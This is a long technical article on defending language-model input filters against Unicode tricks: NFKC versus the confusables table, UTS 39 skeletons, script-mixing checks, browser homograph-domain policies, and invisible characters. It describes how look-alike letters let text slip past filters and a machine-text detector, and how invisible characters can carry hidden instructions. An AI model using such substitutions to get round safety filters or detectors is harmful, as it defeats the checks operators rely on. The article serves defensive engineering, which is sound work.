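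| Characters | Number | Look-alike table | NFKC, then lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | f | s |
| Styled forms of capital I | 16 | l | i |
| Styled forms of zero | 7 | o | 0 |
| Styled forms of one | 7 | l | 1 |

The long s, which English printers used until about 1800, is the clearest case. Unicode's character data, reproduced in FileFormat.Info's *Unicode Character 'LATIN SMALL LETTER LONG S' (U+017F)*, decomposes ſ to the ordinary s, and NFKC follows that mapping. The look-alike table maps it to f, according to the full list that the same developer, Paul Wood, submitted to Unicode, published in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026). Both mappings make sense because the character is an s that looks like an f.

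The number 31 depends on how Wood counted. He considered only single characters that the table maps to one Latin letter or digit, about 1,400 of them, and he lowercased the NFKC results. NFKC already reduces 766 of those characters to ordinary text without a conflict. It leaves another 605 unchanged, including the Cyrillic а, so a filter still needs the table for them.

Most of the conflicts also have no effect on the result if a program applies NFKC and then looks up every character in the full table. The table maps the plain characters I, 0 and 1 to l, O and l, just as it does their styled forms. A bold I therefore becomes a plain I and then an l, the same result as using the table alone. Only the long s comes out differently. If the program lowercases the text between the two steps, the 16 forms of I also come out differently, as i.

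The order therefore matters most for real words. Applying NFKC first turns "teſt" into "test", which a word list containing "test" will match, but applying the table first turns it into "teft", which the list will miss. In *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium says programs should definitely not use the table to normalize identifiers. The table is meant for testing whether two strings look alike, and that comparison starts from NFD.

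Wood initially called the 31 entries wrong for any system that normalizes before checking. He withdrew that claim in a follow-up, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* (paultendo), after surveying programs that look for confusable names and finding none that applies NFKC before the lookup. The Chromium browser uses NFD, the compiler for the Rust programming language uses NFC, and django-registration, a tool for website accounts, uses no normalization. In those programs, the entries work as intended, recording what a character looks like.

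He also asked the Consortium to document the conflict without changing the mappings. Its technical committee reviewed that round of feedback in April 2026, but the minutes list no action to add a note about it, so developers still have to discover the conflict themselves.

In practice, a filter in front of a language model should use NFKC to produce the copy it checks against the word list, and run the look-alike comparison separately on text that hasn't been through NFKC. Neither mapping determines how the model will treat ſ. A model trained on old books probably treats it as an s, so NFKC, which maps ſ to s, is the better guess.

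### What to send to the model

Once the checks have passed, the team can send the cleaned text, send the original, or refuse messages that cleaning would alter. The right choice depends on what the text is for.

Sending the cleaned text is the safest. The model gets what the filter checked, and nobody has to predict how it would have read the odd characters. If cleaning means NFC, this costs almost nothing. (A programmer asking why two identical-looking file names don't match would lose the one difference that matters, but few people ask that.)

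Cleaning text with NFKC can change its meaning, especially in mathematics. NFKC turns exponents into ordinary digits, and it changes 3¼ cups of flour in a recipe to 31⁄4. A physicist may write a bold v for a velocity and a plain v for its magnitude, and NFKC merges them. Rust's designers chose NFC for identifiers for this kind of reason. paultendo reports that mathematicians wanted to use two forms of the letter pi side by side, which NFKC treats as one.

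NFKC can also change the meaning of code. Suppose a user asks why a program that replaces the character ﬁ with the letters "fi" isn't working. After NFKC, the model receives a program that replaces "fi" with "fi", and it will explain a bug that the user doesn't have. Python applies NFKC to identifiers but not to string literals, so a filter that normalizes the whole file can change what the program does.

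Applying compatibility normalization before tokenization makes quotations inexact. If a historian pastes in "Congreſs" and asks for a faithful transcription, the model will return "Congress". If she asks about the unusual letter, the model won't be able to identify it, because its input contains an ordinary "s".

The alternative is to check both the original and the cleaned version, and forward the original if both pass. This keeps the superscripts and the long s. One check is enough when cleaning changes nothing, as with a lower-case message in plain ASCII. When the versions differ, the filter has two chances to raise a false positive.

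The larger drawback is that the model still receives the unusual characters and may interpret them in a way that neither version captured. Checking both versions covers the NFKC form and the original text, but a look-alike letter has the same code point in both. This choice therefore depends more on other defences, including the model's own training to refuse. The filter must also check every form the text will later take, so a tokenizer that lowercases text or strips accents adds another version to check.

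Rejection suits short fields with a narrow purpose, such as user names, product codes and the names of tools that a model can call. Nobody needs a superscript in a customer number, and a person who gets an error message can retype it. Requirements can also differ between parts of the same address. Under the Unicode Consortium's rules for email addresses, the part before the @ sign must be in NFKC, while the display name only has to be in NFC and may contain emoji. When somebody tries to register an address that breaks the rules, the provider can forbid it or let the person appeal.

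Rejecting every message that normalization would change is far too strict for a chat window. It would block messages from people whose software stores the "é" in "café" as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and with NFKC it would also block any message that uses "m²" for square metres. For open conversation, it is usually better to check both versions and forward the NFC text. A service that only sorts support requests into categories can forward the NFKC text instead, since it loses little if "m²" becomes "m2".

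## Matching look-alike letters across scripts

None of the normalization forms turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, so a filter needs another way to detect when a word contains the wrong one. The usual starting point is Unicode Technical Standard 39, which the Unicode Consortium updated to version 18.0 in August 2026. It defines a test for whether two strings look alike, along with checks on which scripts (writing systems) a string mixes. The Consortium wrote it for identifiers, such as domain names, user names and program variables. A filter in front of a language model checks sentences, and parts of the standard work badly on them.

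### How to compute a skeleton

The look-alike test converts each string into a comparison string called its skeleton. It uses confusables.txt, the look-alike table from the last section, which gives many characters a prototype, meaning one or more characters that stand for everything with that appearance. For example, the prototype of œ is the two letters o and e. A character that isn't in the table is its own prototype.

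The core of the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Remove the characters that Unicode classes as "default ignorable", which are mostly invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, since the replacements can leave combining marks out of order.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. One of the standard's own examples pairs the English word "scope" with five Cyrillic letters that look just like it:

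| Cyrillic character | Code point | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| ѕ | U+0455 | s |
| с | U+0441 | c |
| о | U+043E | o |
| р | U+0440 | p |
| е | U+0435 | e |

NFD does not change these five letters and none of them is ignorable, so only the third step has an effect. It produces the skeleton "scope" in Latin letters, which is also the skeleton of the English word, so the two strings are confusable. The two spellings of "café" become identical in the first step, which represents the "é" in both as an "e" followed by a combining accent.

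The full procedure first arranges the characters in the order a screen would display them. This step matters for Hebrew and Arabic, and a program can skip it for text with no right-to-left letters.

The table changes some Latin text. It maps m to the pair rn, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern".

A program needs to apply the table only once, because the Consortium has already resolved chains of look-alikes. For example, a Coptic letter resembles a Greek symbol that resembles c, and the table maps the Coptic letter straight to c. Tables before version 7.0 sometimes gave a different result on a second pass. Auditors should also compare a library's output with the four steps, even if they read "implements UTS 39" in its documentation. The skeleton function of one Rust library, reproduced in codebrowser.dev's *confusable detection.rs*, decomposes, replaces and decomposes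 again, but has no step that removes ignorable characters.

### Which scripts a string mixes

The standard uses scripts to identify suspicious strings, because a skeleton doesn't show whether the original string was suspicious. Unicode lists the scripts that use each character and treats digits, punctuation and many symbols as common to all scripts. A string is single-script if at least one script contains every character in it. Japanese normally combines three scripts, so the standard counts the combination as one and makes similar allowances for Korean and Chinese.

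The Consortium illustrates the rule with versions of the word "Circle". The version with three Cyrillic letters among the Latin ones is mixed-script, and the version entirely in Cyrillic is single-script. The version with a digit 1 in place of the l and the version in the styled letters that Unicode provides for mathematics are also single-script, because those characters fit any script.

With this definition, the standard divides confusable strings into classes:

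| Class | Definition | Unicode's example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | The strings look alike and have a script in common | Croatian "ljeto" ("summer"), with lj as one character or as two |
| Mixed-script | The strings look alike but have no script in common | "paypal" in Latin, and the same word with a Cyrillic а |
| Whole-script (a special case of mixed-script) | The strings look alike, and each one is in a single script of its own | "scope" in Latin and in Cyrillic |

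Whole-script pairs are the hardest to judge because neither string looks odd by itself. For domain names, the Consortium suggests using the context. The Latin "circle" in circle.com and its Cyrillic double under the Russian ending .рф are both reasonable, but the Cyrillic double under .com may be an attempt to deceive. A chat message has no domain ending to provide this context. The Consortium also warns that checking only whether a string has a double in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic names.

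The standard also ranks strings by how freely they mix scripts:

| Restriction level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Only the 128 ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | Also any string in a single script |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Also Latin mixed with the usual scripts of Japanese, Chinese or Korean |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin mixed with one other script in widespread use, except Cyrillic or Greek |
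| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture, such as "Ωmega" or "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6. Unrestricted | Also characters that don't belong in identifiers |

A string's level is the strictest one it satisfies. Level 4 does not allow Latin to be mixed with Cyrillic or Greek, which both share many letter shapes with it. Browsers use related rules to decide how to display a domain name.

A filter has to apply the levels to one word at a time, because they make little sense for a whole message. The standard's general profile for identifiers doesn't allow spaces, so almost any sentence is "Unrestricted". If a program ignores the spaces, an English sentence that quotes one Russian word still gets level 5, the same as "Toys-Я-Us".

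### What goes wrong in ordinary prose

An identifier system uses skeletons to check whether a new name looks like an existing one. If it finds a false match, the person can pick another name or appeal. A filter compares every word of every message with its list, so the same error rate produces far more false matches, and the writer often can't choose another word.

Because the table maps m to rn, a list of product names that contains "modem" would match every "modern" in the conversation. The table also maps a capital I to a lower-case l, so "AI" matches the name "Al". One of the projects paultendo surveyed in *confusable detection without nfkc* drops the m-to-rn mapping to reduce false positives. The standard permits such changes if the developer publishes a precise list of the mappings added or removed.

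Skeleton matching causes more errors in languages other than English. The Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop", although its writer used only Russian letters and wasn't imitating anything. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so comparing shapes can match it to the wrong number. Ordinary words such as "β-carotene" also mix scripts. Skeletons also omit the invisible joining characters that Persian and Sinhala spelling needs.

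Some of the excess is deliberate. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the table must also treat the first and third as confusable, even if no reader would mix them up. The Consortium considered measuring how close two characters are, but chose the simpler method because a measure would need much more computation and better data. In *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of look-alike domain names, 28 people rated 30 pairs that the table lists for lower-case Latin letters. The median rating was "confusing", but some of the pairs looked plainly different. Resemblance also depends on the font. In *Expand homoglyph normalization to more scripts (esp. Greek)*, a thread on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, a font designer pointed out that the Cyrillic and Latin capital K are identical in PT Serif but differ in Times New Roman.

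The table also has gaps. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, by paultendo, describes a scan of 23,317 characters in 230 fonts that found 793 missing look-alikes. Nearly half are vertical strokes from obscure scripts, so the number overstates the practical problem, but a filter still can't treat the table as complete. The table also can't record two different sequences that look alike only as a whole, because each entry starts from a single character. The Consortium gives the example of the Tamil word "shri", which can be encoded as two different sequences that look identical on some common systems.

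Coverage outside Latin is harder to determine. In *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, paultendo writes that virtually every mapping points to a Latin character. His own earlier count doesn't support this, since only about a fifth of the entries led to a single Latin letter or digit. The Docs.rs documentation for *disarm 0.10.0*, a text-security library, gives about 2,063 mappings from other scripts to Latin, and the library derives another 1,369 mappings to Cyrillic from the same table. His broader complaint about coverage outside Latin has more support, since the Unicode Consortium says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

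A skeleton is an intermediate value useful only for comparison, so it is unsuitable for sending to a model or showing to a user. The Unicode Consortium describes it as "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and compares it to a hash code. Skeletons also change between Unicode versions, so a filter that stores the skeletons of its listed words must recompute them whenever it updates the table, and two services can exchange skeletons only if both use the same version.

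### A test on a detector of machine-written text

Look-alike mapping can make a large difference despite its flaws. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested it on a classifier that labels text as human or machine-written. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on M4, a collection of human and machine text. They used 10,000 English samples from M4, drawn equally from wikiHow, Wikipedia, Reddit, research abstracts and peer reviews, with half for validation and half for testing.

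Creanga and Dinu replaced letters in machine-written samples with look-alikes from other scripts. A classifier that had detected every original sample missed 41 percent of the altered ones at substitution rates of both 20 and 30 percent. Creanga and Dinu attribute this to the tokenizer, which turns familiar words into rare or unknown tokens when their letters change.

| Text given to the classifier | Altered samples that it missed |
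|---|---|
| Altered text as it was | 41% |
| After NFKC | 41% |
| After replacing common look-alikes with Latin letters | 2% |

NFKC predictably had no effect. The defence that worked used a small lookup table rather than the standard's full procedure. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that a curated table helped a different detector when applied with other clean-up just before classification.

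The drop from 41 to 2 percent is convincing evidence that NFKC alone isn't enough. It is weaker evidence of how well a small table would work elsewhere. The paper doesn't report how much the table overlapped with the list of letters used in the attack, and a table that lists exactly those letters will always look effective. It also doesn't give the number of samples behind these percentages. In another of the paper's results, the attack succeeds 30 percent of the time at the classifier's default threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

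The samples were all in English, so the tests can't show whether converting Cyrillic letters to Latin damages real Russian text. This limitation matters most for anyone building a multilingual filter. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the mapping. Even without the mapping, the classifier labelled 76.3 percent of formal human writing as machine-written at its default threshold. A stricter threshold removed those errors but cut detection of machine text to 1.2 percent.

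The experiment also measured only whether the classifier missed the altered text, not whether a language model could still understand it.

### Comparing skeletons with a word list

The most direct use of the standard is to compute a skeleton for each listed word and each word of the message, then compare them. This is closest to what the Consortium intended, because the skeletons are used only for comparison and the message doesn't change. It suits a short list of names that people might impersonate, such as brands or staff accounts.

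A filter that converts look-alike letters must apply the same conversion to the text it checks and the words it compares that text with. Volunteers write the rules that Wikipedia's abuse filter uses to check edits. In those rules they can use ccnorm, a function that replaces look-alikes using Wikimedia's own table. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *ccnorm revamp*, rule writers often converted the edit but compared it with unconverted words, which gave unpredictable results. The developers added a function that converts both.

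Converting both the filter's words and the text it checks preserves the intended matches, but it can't separate words that the conversion table has merged. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enhance Equivset with regard to Persian/Arabic characters*, a user objected that Wikimedia's table turned the Arabic letter ع into a Latin E, which put an E in the middle of Persian words. Another volunteer replied that this was harmless as long as the listed words were converted too, and that removing the mapping would break filters on the English Wikipedia. The first user responded that some rules contain more than a hundred words, and that a pattern containing a Latin E would now catch عام, an ordinary Arabic word for "year".

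The new function causes a different kind of false positive because it matches a listed string anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. A Portuguese-speaking volunteer noted that one insult is also part of "aviador" ("aviator"). His rules used patterns that specify where a word starts and ends and which endings it may take, but such patterns are awkward to combine with look-alike conversion.

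A filter can avoid the "modem" problem by skipping the skeleton test for words in plain ASCII. It then misses digits used in place of letters, but a separate list can catch those. Words written entirely in another script need a similar exception, unless the team accepts blocking some ordinary Russian words.

### Folding a chosen set of letters

A filter can replace, or fold, look-alike letters in its own copy of the message and run its usual checks on the result, instead of comparing skeletons. This works for trained classifiers as well as word lists because the output is readable text. Creanga and Dinu did this. It is difficult to choose which letters to fold.

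A cautious list contains only letters that are practically identical. Unicode publishes one called intentional.txt, with characters that a designer would probably draw the same way in matching typefaces. IANA's *cross script homoglyphs 05*, a table of rules for domain names, also marks Latin a and Cyrillic а as identical. Such lists miss looser resemblances but do little harm.

Wikimedia's table matches characters much more loosely than Unicode's. Wikimedia's *equivset* documentation gives an example in which "sp00f" becomes "SPOOF". In *Augment our AntiSpoof normalization data with Unicode/CLDR data*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, developers found that Unicode's table covers only close resemblances and doesn't pair 5 with S. They also found that Unicode's table includes pairs no word filter needs, such as two symbols for the moon. A volunteer favoured importing Unicode's mappings in bulk, but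 the project declined. Keeping a private table means that somebody has to keep adding the letters that users find missing.

Folding every Cyrillic а, с and о in a Russian message into Latin would produce a mixture of scripts that a classifier has seldom seen. Wikimedia's search engine avoids this by changing only words that already mix Latin and Cyrillic. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Normalize homoglyphs in mixed-script tokens when possible* describes a search for Озон, a Russian company's name, that missed pages where someone had typed the first letter in Latin. The search engine now tries converting each mixed word entirely to Latin, then entirely to Cyrillic, and keeps a version only if it ends up in a single script. For this word, the Latin attempt fails because н has no lower-case Latin look-alike, and the Cyrillic attempt succeeds. The index stores the repaired word alongside the original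 in case the mixture was intentional.

The developers tested the program on 10,000 random articles in each of several languages:

| Language | Words and other tokens checked | Repaired versions added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 2,911,553 | 1,064 | 0.037% |
| Serbian | 1,396,669 | 154 | 0.011% |
| Polish | 1,559,745 | 32 | 0.002% |
| English | 3,165,891 | 30 | 0.001% |

They also inspected the words that the program newly treated as the same and found the intended kinds of matches, such as a Belarusian place name with one Latin letter. Encyclopedia articles are tidier than chat, so a chat service should measure its own traffic. Still, these figures suggest that folding only mixed-script words leaves nearly all ordinary text unchanged.

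The rollout ran into a problem on the English and Italian sites, where a later step split words at apostrophes. "Tolstoy's" with a Cyrillic у caused an error because the search program had produced two versions of the word, the splitter cut up both, and the index rejected the order of the pieces. A filter that adds a folded copy to an existing chain of steps can fail the same way, so the team should test the whole chain.

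Wikimedia's tool handles only Latin and Cyrillic, and the request to add Greek is still open. Trey Jones, its developer, thinks the most important part of the design is keeping the original string.

### Flagging words that mix scripts

A filter can also flag words that mix scripts, without replacing any letters. This needs no look-alike table, so it can catch characters that a table omits, as long as they belong to a different script from their neighbours. It can't catch a word written entirely in look-alikes from one script, or one that uses digits or styled letters as substitutes.

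The check flags many innocent words. Wikimedia's *icu token repair* attributes mixed-script words on its sites more often to typing mistakes, missing keys and careless copying than to vandalism. Some are deliberate, such as the band name "KoЯn". A Ukrainian writer whose keyboard has no Cyrillic i may type the Latin one instead. The word looks correct on screen, so if a filter blocked the message, the writer would not know what was wrong.

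Styled letters, which this check treats as belonging to any script, are also common in ordinary use. *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections for linguistics, notes that people on social media widely use look-alike characters as decorative typefaces. NFKC already converts most of these to plain letters in the filter's copy.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare skeletons | Short lists of names | Merges ordinary words, such as "modem" and "modern" |
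| Fold chosen letters | Word lists and classifiers | Misses letters outside the list, and damages other languages if applied to every word |
| Flag mixed scripts | Deciding which words need a closer look | Misses words entirely in another script, and flags typing errors |

For a multilingual chat service, the methods work best together. The filter can use script mixing to flag suspicious words, fold only those words with a cautious list, and check both the folded copy and the original. It should look for mixed scripts and compute any skeletons before applying NFKC, which maps a few characters differently from the look-alike table. A mixed-script word that triggers no check after folding can go through, and the model should receive the message as typed, apart from the usual conversion to NFC.

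That arrangement still misses a listed English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. The filter can catch such words by comparing skeletons, but only for the few terms where the team will accept occasional false matches with real Russian words. A lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence is more suspicious than the same word in a Russian paragraph. It may still be a legitimate quotation, so it is a better reason for a second check than for a refusal.

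## What browsers learned from look-alike domain names

Browsers have dealt with look-alike letters for more than twenty years, far longer than language models have had filters. People read the address bar to check that they are on their bank's site, but an address with one Cyrillic letter in it can belong to someone else. Security researchers call this deception a homograph attack. Browser makers debated their defences in public and counted how many legitimate names each rule would wrongly flag, so their record is useful to anyone designing a filter.

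### How é gets into a domain name

Domain names originally used only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the hyphen. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, a 2003 specification opened them to most Unicode characters, and a revision called IDNA2008 replaced it a few years later. Names that use these additional characters, such as café.com, are called internationalized domain names. The DNS, the directory that computers use to look up names, still works in ASCII, so the browser first converts each non-ASCII part of the name to Punycode, an ASCII spelling that starts with xn--. For example, "café" becomes xn--caf-dma.

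Punycode writes the ASCII letters of "café" first ("caf"), then a hyphen, then an encoded number that specifies which character to insert and where. The numbering counts from zero through every position where each character could be inserted, starting with code point 128, the first outside ASCII. "caf" has four such positions, and é is 105 code points after 128, so an é before the c is number 105 × 4 = 420. An é after the f is number 423, which Punycode encodes as "dma". The conversion is reversible, so a browser can display either form.

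The browser converts the name to lower case and NFC before encoding it, so both spellings of "café" lead to the same site. This conversion does not remove look-alike letters.

### From microsoft.com to apple.com

Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the problem in "The Homograph Attack" (2002) and registered a version of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters to demonstrate it. Three years later, after a report from Eric Johanson, Mozilla (2005) switched Firefox to displaying every internationalized name as Punycode, which it called a temporary measure. The change stopped the deception but also made every Russian or Greek address unreadable, even to people who knew those alphabets.

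Mozilla next made a list of trusted top-level domains (endings such as .com) and displayed internationalized names normally only under those. To get its ending on the list, a registry (the organization that runs an ending) needed a convincing policy against look-alikes. According to an early Mozilla statement published by CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, the list had 21 endings. It didn't scale because, as Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains, internationalized names didn't work at all under many endings whose registries had never applied, and hundreds of new endings were on the way.

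In 2012 Firefox therefore began displaying names outside the trusted domain endings normally if their letters came from one script or an approved combination of scripts. When developers tested this rule on almost 900,000 names, it rejected around 20,000, according to Mozilla, and someone then had to check those for legitimate names.

Script rules don't catch a name written entirely in Cyrillic. In 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng demonstrated this with five Cyrillic letters that look like "apple", followed by .com. Chrome and Firefox both displayed it. Mozilla's bug report, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, describes the real and imitation addresses as identical on those systems. In Punycode the imitation is xn--80ak6aa92e, which doesn't resemble "apple".

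Browser makers responded differently to look-alike domain names, according to a message posted at the time on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide. Google changed Chrome to show these names as Punycode, Microsoft's browser displayed them according to the operating system's language, and Mozilla left Firefox unchanged.

### Chrome's policy, rule by rule

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes Chrome's current policy. Chrome applies it separately to each label, the part of a name between two dots. It starts from the ASCII form that the DNS will look up and decodes it to Unicode, so it checks the same name that the network uses. If decoding fails, Chrome displays Punycode.

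Chrome also shows a label as Punycode if it contains a character that Unicode's security standard doesn't allow in identifiers, or one on Chrome's own list of banned characters.

Chrome then checks for mixed scripts. It follows the standard's "Highly Restrictive" level, except that only unaccented Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones. When Chromium's developers tightened the rule to this level, they argued that the major registries already refused other mixtures with Latin, so honest site owners would hardly notice.

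Chrome also rejects labels that combine two sets of digits, such as European and Bengali, or repeat the same combining mark, since the repetition may be invisible. It accepts some characters only where they normally appear, such as the raised dot between two l's in Catalan. It also rejects labels made up of digits and characters that look like digits, and certain patterns that its developers consider dangerous.

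Chrome's whole-script rule addresses the attack demonstrated in 2017. If every letter in a Cyrillic label looks like a Latin letter, Chrome displays the label in Punycode unless the domain ending is also Cyrillic or hosts many Cyrillic names, as .ua does. A label with at least one letter that has no Latin look-alike is exempt from this rule.

Finally, Chrome strips the accents from the name, computes its skeleton and compares the result with a list of popular domains. This is stricter than the standard's test, which keeps accents and so treats "googlé" and "google" as different.

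| Name | Chrome displays | Firefox 147 displays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ebay.com with a Cyrillic а | Punycode | Punycode | Mixes Latin and Cyrillic |
| сор.com (Russian for "litter") | Punycode | Punycode | Every letter has a Latin double |
| сор.рф | The name itself | The name itself | The ending is Cyrillic |
| googlé.com | Punycode | The name itself | Only Chrome compares it with popular domains |

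Punycode in the address bar helps only users who notice it. Chrome therefore also shows a full-page warning when a domain name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently used. The user can click "Ignore" to continue. Chrome skips the warning for sites the user visits often and when a company redirects its own look-alike address to its main one.

### Why Firefox held out, and what it does now

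Mozilla's reasons for refusing in 2017 apply to filters as well. Gervase Markham, who defended Mozilla's policy in the bug report, wanted Firefox to treat all scripts equally and show each name the same way in every copy. He argued that if the internet had begun in Russia, users of the Latin alphabet would resent a rule that treated their letters as suspicious. He also doubted the threat, saying that phishers made enough money without such tricks and that he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to this one.

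He thought the registries should deal with look-alike names, because they know which names already exist. Some refuse a name that looks like an existing one or reserve it for the same owner. Many also publish the characters they accept. Tucows' *IDN Reference table for Cyrillic script* (2025) lists Cyrillic letters, digits and the hyphen, so a name registered under it can't include a Latin а. ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Cyrillic Script* (2025) sets rules for top-level domains. But a list of permitted letters can't stop an imitation written entirely in Cyrillic, so the registry also has to compare each new name with those already registered.

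Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla security engineer, pointed out a gap in this plan. Registries don't control what a domain's owner puts in front of the domain, so they can't stop look-alike labels there. Others in the discussion favoured Microsoft's approach of going by the user's language, but were told that many Russian speakers use English Windows. Language settings also don't help when both look-alikes belong to the same language. Japanese, for example, uses both 口 ("mouth") and ロ ("ro"), which are hard to tell apart in most fonts.

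Mozilla kept to its position for years. It told Krebs on Security (2018) that limits on script mixing had solved almost all such spoofing. As late as August 2024, a developer wrote in Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working* that no general rule could stop the apple.com imitation without breaking every Cyrillic .com name. In the same discussion, a colleague announced a fix for the imitation.

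The fix is a compromise much like Chrome's. In Debian's copy of the Firefox 147 source code, *nsIDNService.cpp* lists 28 Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes. Firefox shows a label as Punycode if all its Cyrillic letters are on the list, unless the top-level domain is in Cyrillic or is one of eight others, such as .bg for Bulgaria. The check is on by default in Firefox 148, according to Debian's copy of *StaticPrefList.yaml*. Mozilla added a similar check for Thai in Firefox 132. The Thai list is twice as long on desktop Linux, where seven more characters look Latin.

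Firefox also restricts some letters to certain country domains. It accepts ə only under Azerbaijan's .az, and the Icelandic þ and ð only under .is and .fo. Other rules resemble Chrome's. After receiving a report about a Japanese vowel-lengthening mark that looks like a hyphen, Mozilla planned to copy Chromium's checks, and Firefox 147 accepts the mark only after a kana character. Mozilla's page on the algorithm is outdated and still describes whole-script look-alikes as permitted.

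### How well the defences work

In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) used an automated tool to run more than 9,000 test cases on Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer, plus Chrome on Android and Safari on iOS. They treated each browser as a black box and tested versions released between January 2015 and April 2020.

Every browser tested had weaknesses that let some imitations through, and Chrome had resumed displaying certain look-alikes that it once caught. In a separate user study, people found the names that got through highly deceptive. The tests can't measure how often people encountered such names in practice.

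The study ends in April 2020, before Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and before Firefox added its Cyrillic and Thai checks. Accented letters have been harder to deal with. In 2020, researchers from the University of Illinois, where most of Hu's team worked, reported to Mozilla that imitations using certain accented Latin letters consistently appeared as normal text. Four years later, Mozilla's *IDN policy bypass using ī (U+012B)* described a live phishing page that copied ripple.com. Its address was ripple.net with a line over the i, and the person who reported it found that Chromium displayed it too. This may be because removing the accent gives ripple.net, which doesn't match ripple.com.

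Firefox has no list of popular domains to compare with. A developer in the same thread recalled an old, unsuccessful attempt to ship one. New flaws also keep appearing elsewhere in the display code. Firefox 137 fixed one that let certain Unicode characters in an address hide a page's true origin, according to *CVE-2025-3029* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

### What a filter can borrow

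The browser practice most worth copying is measuring how many existing names a rule would affect before it goes live. Chromium's developers tested an earlier version of their policy on real registrations. It turned 48 of about 200,000 internationalized names under .xyz into Punycode, and 3 of about 25,000 under .jp. The whole-script rule of 2017 affected about 2,800 of roughly a million under .com, or less than 0.3 percent. The share of Cyrillic names affected must be higher, because the million includes Chinese and other names to which the rule could never apply. A filter team should likewise report false positives separately for each language, because an overall average will hide higher rates in some of them.

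The all-or-nothing test also tolerates loose matches. Firefox's list includes ю, which only loosely resembles Latin letters. This does little harm because the rule requires every Cyrillic letter to be on the list, but a filter that converted each ю to Latin would garble ordinary Russian text. A filter can instead apply the same test to a Cyrillic word in an otherwise English message and examine it more closely only if every letter has a Latin look-alike.

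Browsers also show why controls need retesting after every update. In 2024 a rewrite of Firefox's domain code broke a setting that made the browser always display Punycode. Users could still switch the setting on, but it did nothing. A user noticed the problem in a test version, and Mozilla restored the setting. A filter's normalization switch could fail in the same way, and a test that checks only whether the switch is on would miss the failure.

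Much of the rest doesn't transfer to safety filters. Browsers' lists of look-alike characters record what looks alike to people, because a homograph attack has to fool a person. A filter bypass depends on whether the model can still interpret the altered text, and visual similarity is only a rough guide to which spellings a model will treat as the same word.

A browser has an easier comparison to make than a filter for harmful requests does. A look-alike domain name has to match one particular name almost exactly in appearance, and the browser can keep a list of the likeliest targets. The filter has no comparable list of sentences to check against, because a user can phrase the same request in countless ways.

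Mistakes also do less harm in a browser. A site that Chrome shows in Punycode still opens, and its owner loses only a readable address. A filter can't do the same with a message to a model, because the model can't be relied on to read a Russian question in Punycode. A rule that is acceptable for choosing how to display an address may therefore be far too strict for refusing a message. The closest equivalent to Punycode would appear on a reviewer's screen, where a filter can print the code points of a suspicious word next to the original.

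Some parts of an AI product work like domain names. A company that lets customers name their own assistants or tools is in effect a registry. It has a list of every existing name and can refuse a look-alike at registration, which is where Mozilla argued such checks belong. Links in messages and model replies contain actual domain names, so a pipeline can extract these and apply the browsers' rules to them, while the filter's other checks handle the surrounding text.

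## Handling invisible characters

Unicode has several hundred characters that are normally invisible, so they are harder for a reader to notice than look-alike letters. Most have legitimate uses, such as controlling how Persian letters join or combining emoji, so a filter can't simply ban them. But one placed inside a word can stop a filter from recognizing the word, and a run of them can encode a whole sentence that a person never sees. Models differ in whether they follow such hidden text, so a pipeline shouldn't rely on the model to ignore it.

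### What these characters are for

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, explains the main families:

| Character | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks where a line may break in languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner (U+200D and U+200C) | Control whether neighbouring letters connect; the joiner also combines several emoji into one |
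| Word joiner (U+2060) | Prevents a line break, for example before the plus sign in "base+delta" |
| Soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Marks where a program may hyphenate a long word |
| Combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) | Keeps accents in a chosen order, and lets Slovak software sort "c" and "h" separately where it would normally treat "ch" as one letter |
| Variation selectors | Choose between versions of the character before them |
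| Tag characters (U+E0001 and U+E0020 to U+E007F) | Spell out the region in a few flag emoji |

Korean has invisible fillers that stand in for a missing part of a syllable, and musical notation and shorthand have invisible characters too. The controls that change the order of right-to-left text are also invisible but need separate treatment.

U+FEFF is harder to classify because its function depends on its position. At the start of a file it is the byte order mark, which indicates how the text is encoded. Anywhere else it prevents a line break, as the word joiner does. A program that appends one file to another can accidentally leave a byte order mark in the middle, so finding one there is weak evidence of an attempt to evade a filter.

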